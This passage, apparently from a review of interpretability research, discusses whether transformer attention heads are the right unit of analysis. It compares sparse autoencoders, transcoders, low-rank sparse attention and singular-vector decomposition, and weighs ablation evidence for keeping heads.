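In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some behaviours were spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". At least three people, including Jermyn and Luger, co-wrote both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

Jermyn and colleagues compared totals over thousands of features and found that a layer is easier to describe when features can use several heads. Luger and colleagues want a specific example of a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The totals can make it likely that such a behaviour exists without identifying one. Luger and colleagues say Haiku's boundary heads do not qualify, because each can be interpreted by itself even though they share a task.

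Two other findings fall short for the same reason. The first is from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which replaced attention layers with many small units and found that about 25% of them drew on several of the original heads. One of these units predicts "you" by induction in Pythia-160M and draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer. But both heads visibly do induction, so the behaviour can be seen in either head alone.

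The other comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a small model's weights into rank-1 pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most of the other heads there also attend to recent tokens. The same two pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, seem to produce this pattern in all these heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had almost no effect.

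Bushnaq and colleagues also found weak evidence that these heads read from different parts of the residual stream. That could explain why several heads share the job, because the OV circuit's limited rank restricts how much one head can carry from the previous token. The researchers do not call this superposition, a term they reserve for layers that spread a set of computations over a smaller number of heads.

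There is therefore good evidence that heads share work. The stronger claim, that models hide behaviours in combinations of heads, rests on indirect evidence.

### What could replace the head

Researchers have proposed several smaller or more flexible units.

| Method | What it divides | Can one unit span several heads? | How it treats the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The layer's output | Yes | Starts after attention has happened |
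| Multi-token transcoder | The layer's output, predicted from its input | Yes | Combines the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | The layer's output, predicted from its input | Yes | Learns new QK circuits, shared by groups of units |
| Singular-vector decomposition | Each head's weights | No | Divides the QK circuit into directions |

**Attention-output autoencoders.** Kissane and colleagues, who used this method to revise the account of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, join the weighted sums of values from all the heads in a layer into one long vector and train a sparse autoencoder on it. Each stretch of the vector belongs to one head, so they can measure how much of a feature comes from each. If $d_{f,h}$ is the part of feature $f$'s direction that belongs to head $h$, the head's share is

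$$\frac{\|d_{f,h}\|}{\sum_m \|d_{f,m}\|}$$

For example, if the parts for two heads have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the shares are 57% and 43%.

The autoencoders preserved 76% to 99% of each layer's contribution to GPT-2 small's predictions, with about 3 to 21 features active at a time. The researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. They also inspected the ten features with the largest share from each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

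They checked one of these heads, in layer 10, without using the autoencoder. The head helps copy digits that appeared earlier in a text and predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in that layer.

The 90% figure is less certain than this one case, because ten features can look unrelated and still follow a general template, as the answer-selection head illustrates. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed more abstract patterns. The method can also identify what a layer writes and which heads wrote it, but it leaves the QK circuit unexplained, so it can't show why those heads attended where they did.

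He et al. train a much wider attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), to imitate the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replace the 32 heads in a layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which only 128 are active at any token. Each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction, so one number describes its output, and they can trace that number back to the tokens that contributed to it.

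They found Lorsa versions of induction, successor and copy suppression heads, as well as attention sinks. Some units respond to a topic, such as the presidency, and attend to its keywords from all the later tokens in a sentence. Others carry numbers to the end of a sum. For "36+62=", three units describe the first number:

- One is active if the number is between 27 and 43.
- One is active if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6.
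- One is active if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8.

Only 36 meets all three conditions. No unit retrieves "36" as such, yet together the three identify it exactly.

Lorsa is less successful at explaining attention patterns. Its heads share QK circuits in groups of 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the heads in a group sometimes have no clear connection. When He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions, the imitation became markedly worse. Most Lorsa heads are rarely or never active, the method treats each layer separately, and part of the original output remains unexplained. Lorsa's errors tend to occur on the same tokens as those of sparse autoencoders, so both methods may be failing to capture the same thing.

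A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces with mutually perpendicular input directions and mutually perpendicular output directions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) apply this decomposition to every QK circuit, OV circuit and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. They then learn a number between 0 and 1 for each piece, with a penalty for keeping pieces not needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

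On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the pieces gave the same answer as the full model 77% of the time, with an accuracy of 70% compared with the full model's 79%. Ahmad and colleagues also report that removing over 95% of the pieces had "minimal impact" on two other tasks. That description is fair for choosing pronouns, where agreement with the full model was 86%, but too generous for comparing numbers, where it was 33%.

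They describe three directions inside one of the name movers. One separates names such as "Mary" from words for actions, such as "gave". Another is strongest on names, and usually stronger at a name's first mention than at later ones. The third is 20 to 25 times stronger on the first token of the text than on any other. These could all be parts of one job, since a head that attends to names needs to recognise them and may need somewhere to attend when there are none. The three directions are therefore weaker evidence of several unrelated jobs than the line-width head's three clusters are.

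The decomposition also requires directions to be perpendicular, so if two features used by a head are not, it cannot return both unchanged. If a head copies two words equally strongly, any rotated pair of directions is equally valid, so the result need not correspond to either word. Because the method handles each head separately, it cannot find behaviours that several heads share. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the directions are meaningful and have not fully established what each one causes.

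### Why copying breaks into pieces

Autoencoder features, transcoder features and Lorsa heads each write along a single direction. This works well for a narrow rule that always has the same result, but not for copying, where the output has to vary with the attended token. Suppose a head copies three words whose vectors $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. Its OV circuit must contain

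$$t_1 t_1^T + t_2 t_2^T + t_3 t_3^T$$

which has rank 3. A rank-1 unit can supply just one of these terms, so the method needs three units for what is really one rule.

Breaking attention into smaller pieces makes each piece easy to label but obscures the rule they have in common. Kissane et al. found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token by induction. He et al. list separate Lorsa heads for induction on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian. Luger et al. think that copying and succession may make more sense as single units of higher rank.

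It is unclear how large such units should be. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder features by shared attention pattern and found a smooth range of group sizes. If attention behaviours were either narrow rules or broad copying, the features should have formed many small groups and a few large ones.

Researchers have also struggled to divide the choice of where to attend into rank-1 pieces. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns by pairing each query feature with one key feature, but couldn't do so accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. Almost all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features. Luger and colleagues suggest that many behaviours might need only 2 to 6 dimensions, though some may need nearly as many as a whole head has.

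### The case for keeping heads

Heads have an advantage over all these alternatives because they are parts of the original model. Researchers can remove them exactly, without training a second network that may introduce errors. Similar kinds of head, such as induction and successor heads, also recur in different models. Removing one kind can destroy a single ability, such as naming capitals, without harming others.

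Closer study can also make heads look more specialised than they first seemed. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer that appear redundant. Kissane and colleagues tested them on repeated random tokens and found that one attends strongly to the expected position only when at least two preceding tokens match, while the other needs only one. They then edited ordinary texts with longer matches so that only one token matched. The first head's average attention to the expected position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

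In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied larger models that write code, treating attention patterns as images and training a network to fill in hidden parts of them. A network trained on patterns from the 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 did almost as well on patterns from the 7-billion-parameter version as a network trained on that version. This shows that the shapes of attention patterns recur across models of one family, though heads with similar patterns can still produce different outputs.

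Katzy and colleagues also switched off the heads whose patterns best predicted whether a completion would be correct. In their most successful test, on predicting the ends of lines, they used 2,000 completions, and switching off a few heads in the largest model corrected 271 more than it spoiled. Half of the 2,000 had been wrong, which left more room for improvement than usual. Switching off too many of the selected heads made every correct completion wrong, whereas switching off random heads reduced the number of correct completions gradually.

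So some heads matter far more than others. But accuracy rose both when the researchers removed heads associated with correct completions and when they removed heads associated with errors, so their ranking does not show what the heads do. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) uses masking to sort heads by language and reports some specific to English, some specific to Hindi and some used for both. Heads that do several jobs within one language could also produce this result.

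Kadem and Zheng raise a general objection to ablation. If a head has several functions, removing it disrupts all of them, so the damage shows that the head is important but not which function it was serving. They also say that heads seem to take on more functions as models grow. Katzy and colleagues' results are mixed on this, since the 7-billion-parameter model had more heads with widely varying patterns than either the 3-billion or the 15-billion version.

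Ablation can give clear results even if most heads do several things, because researchers usually test one kind of text at a time. A head that also completes web addresses won't be doing that in sentences about Mary giving John a drink, so treating it as a single unit is a reasonable approximation there. The approximation becomes unreliable when someone uses the label from that test to predict what the head will do on other text.
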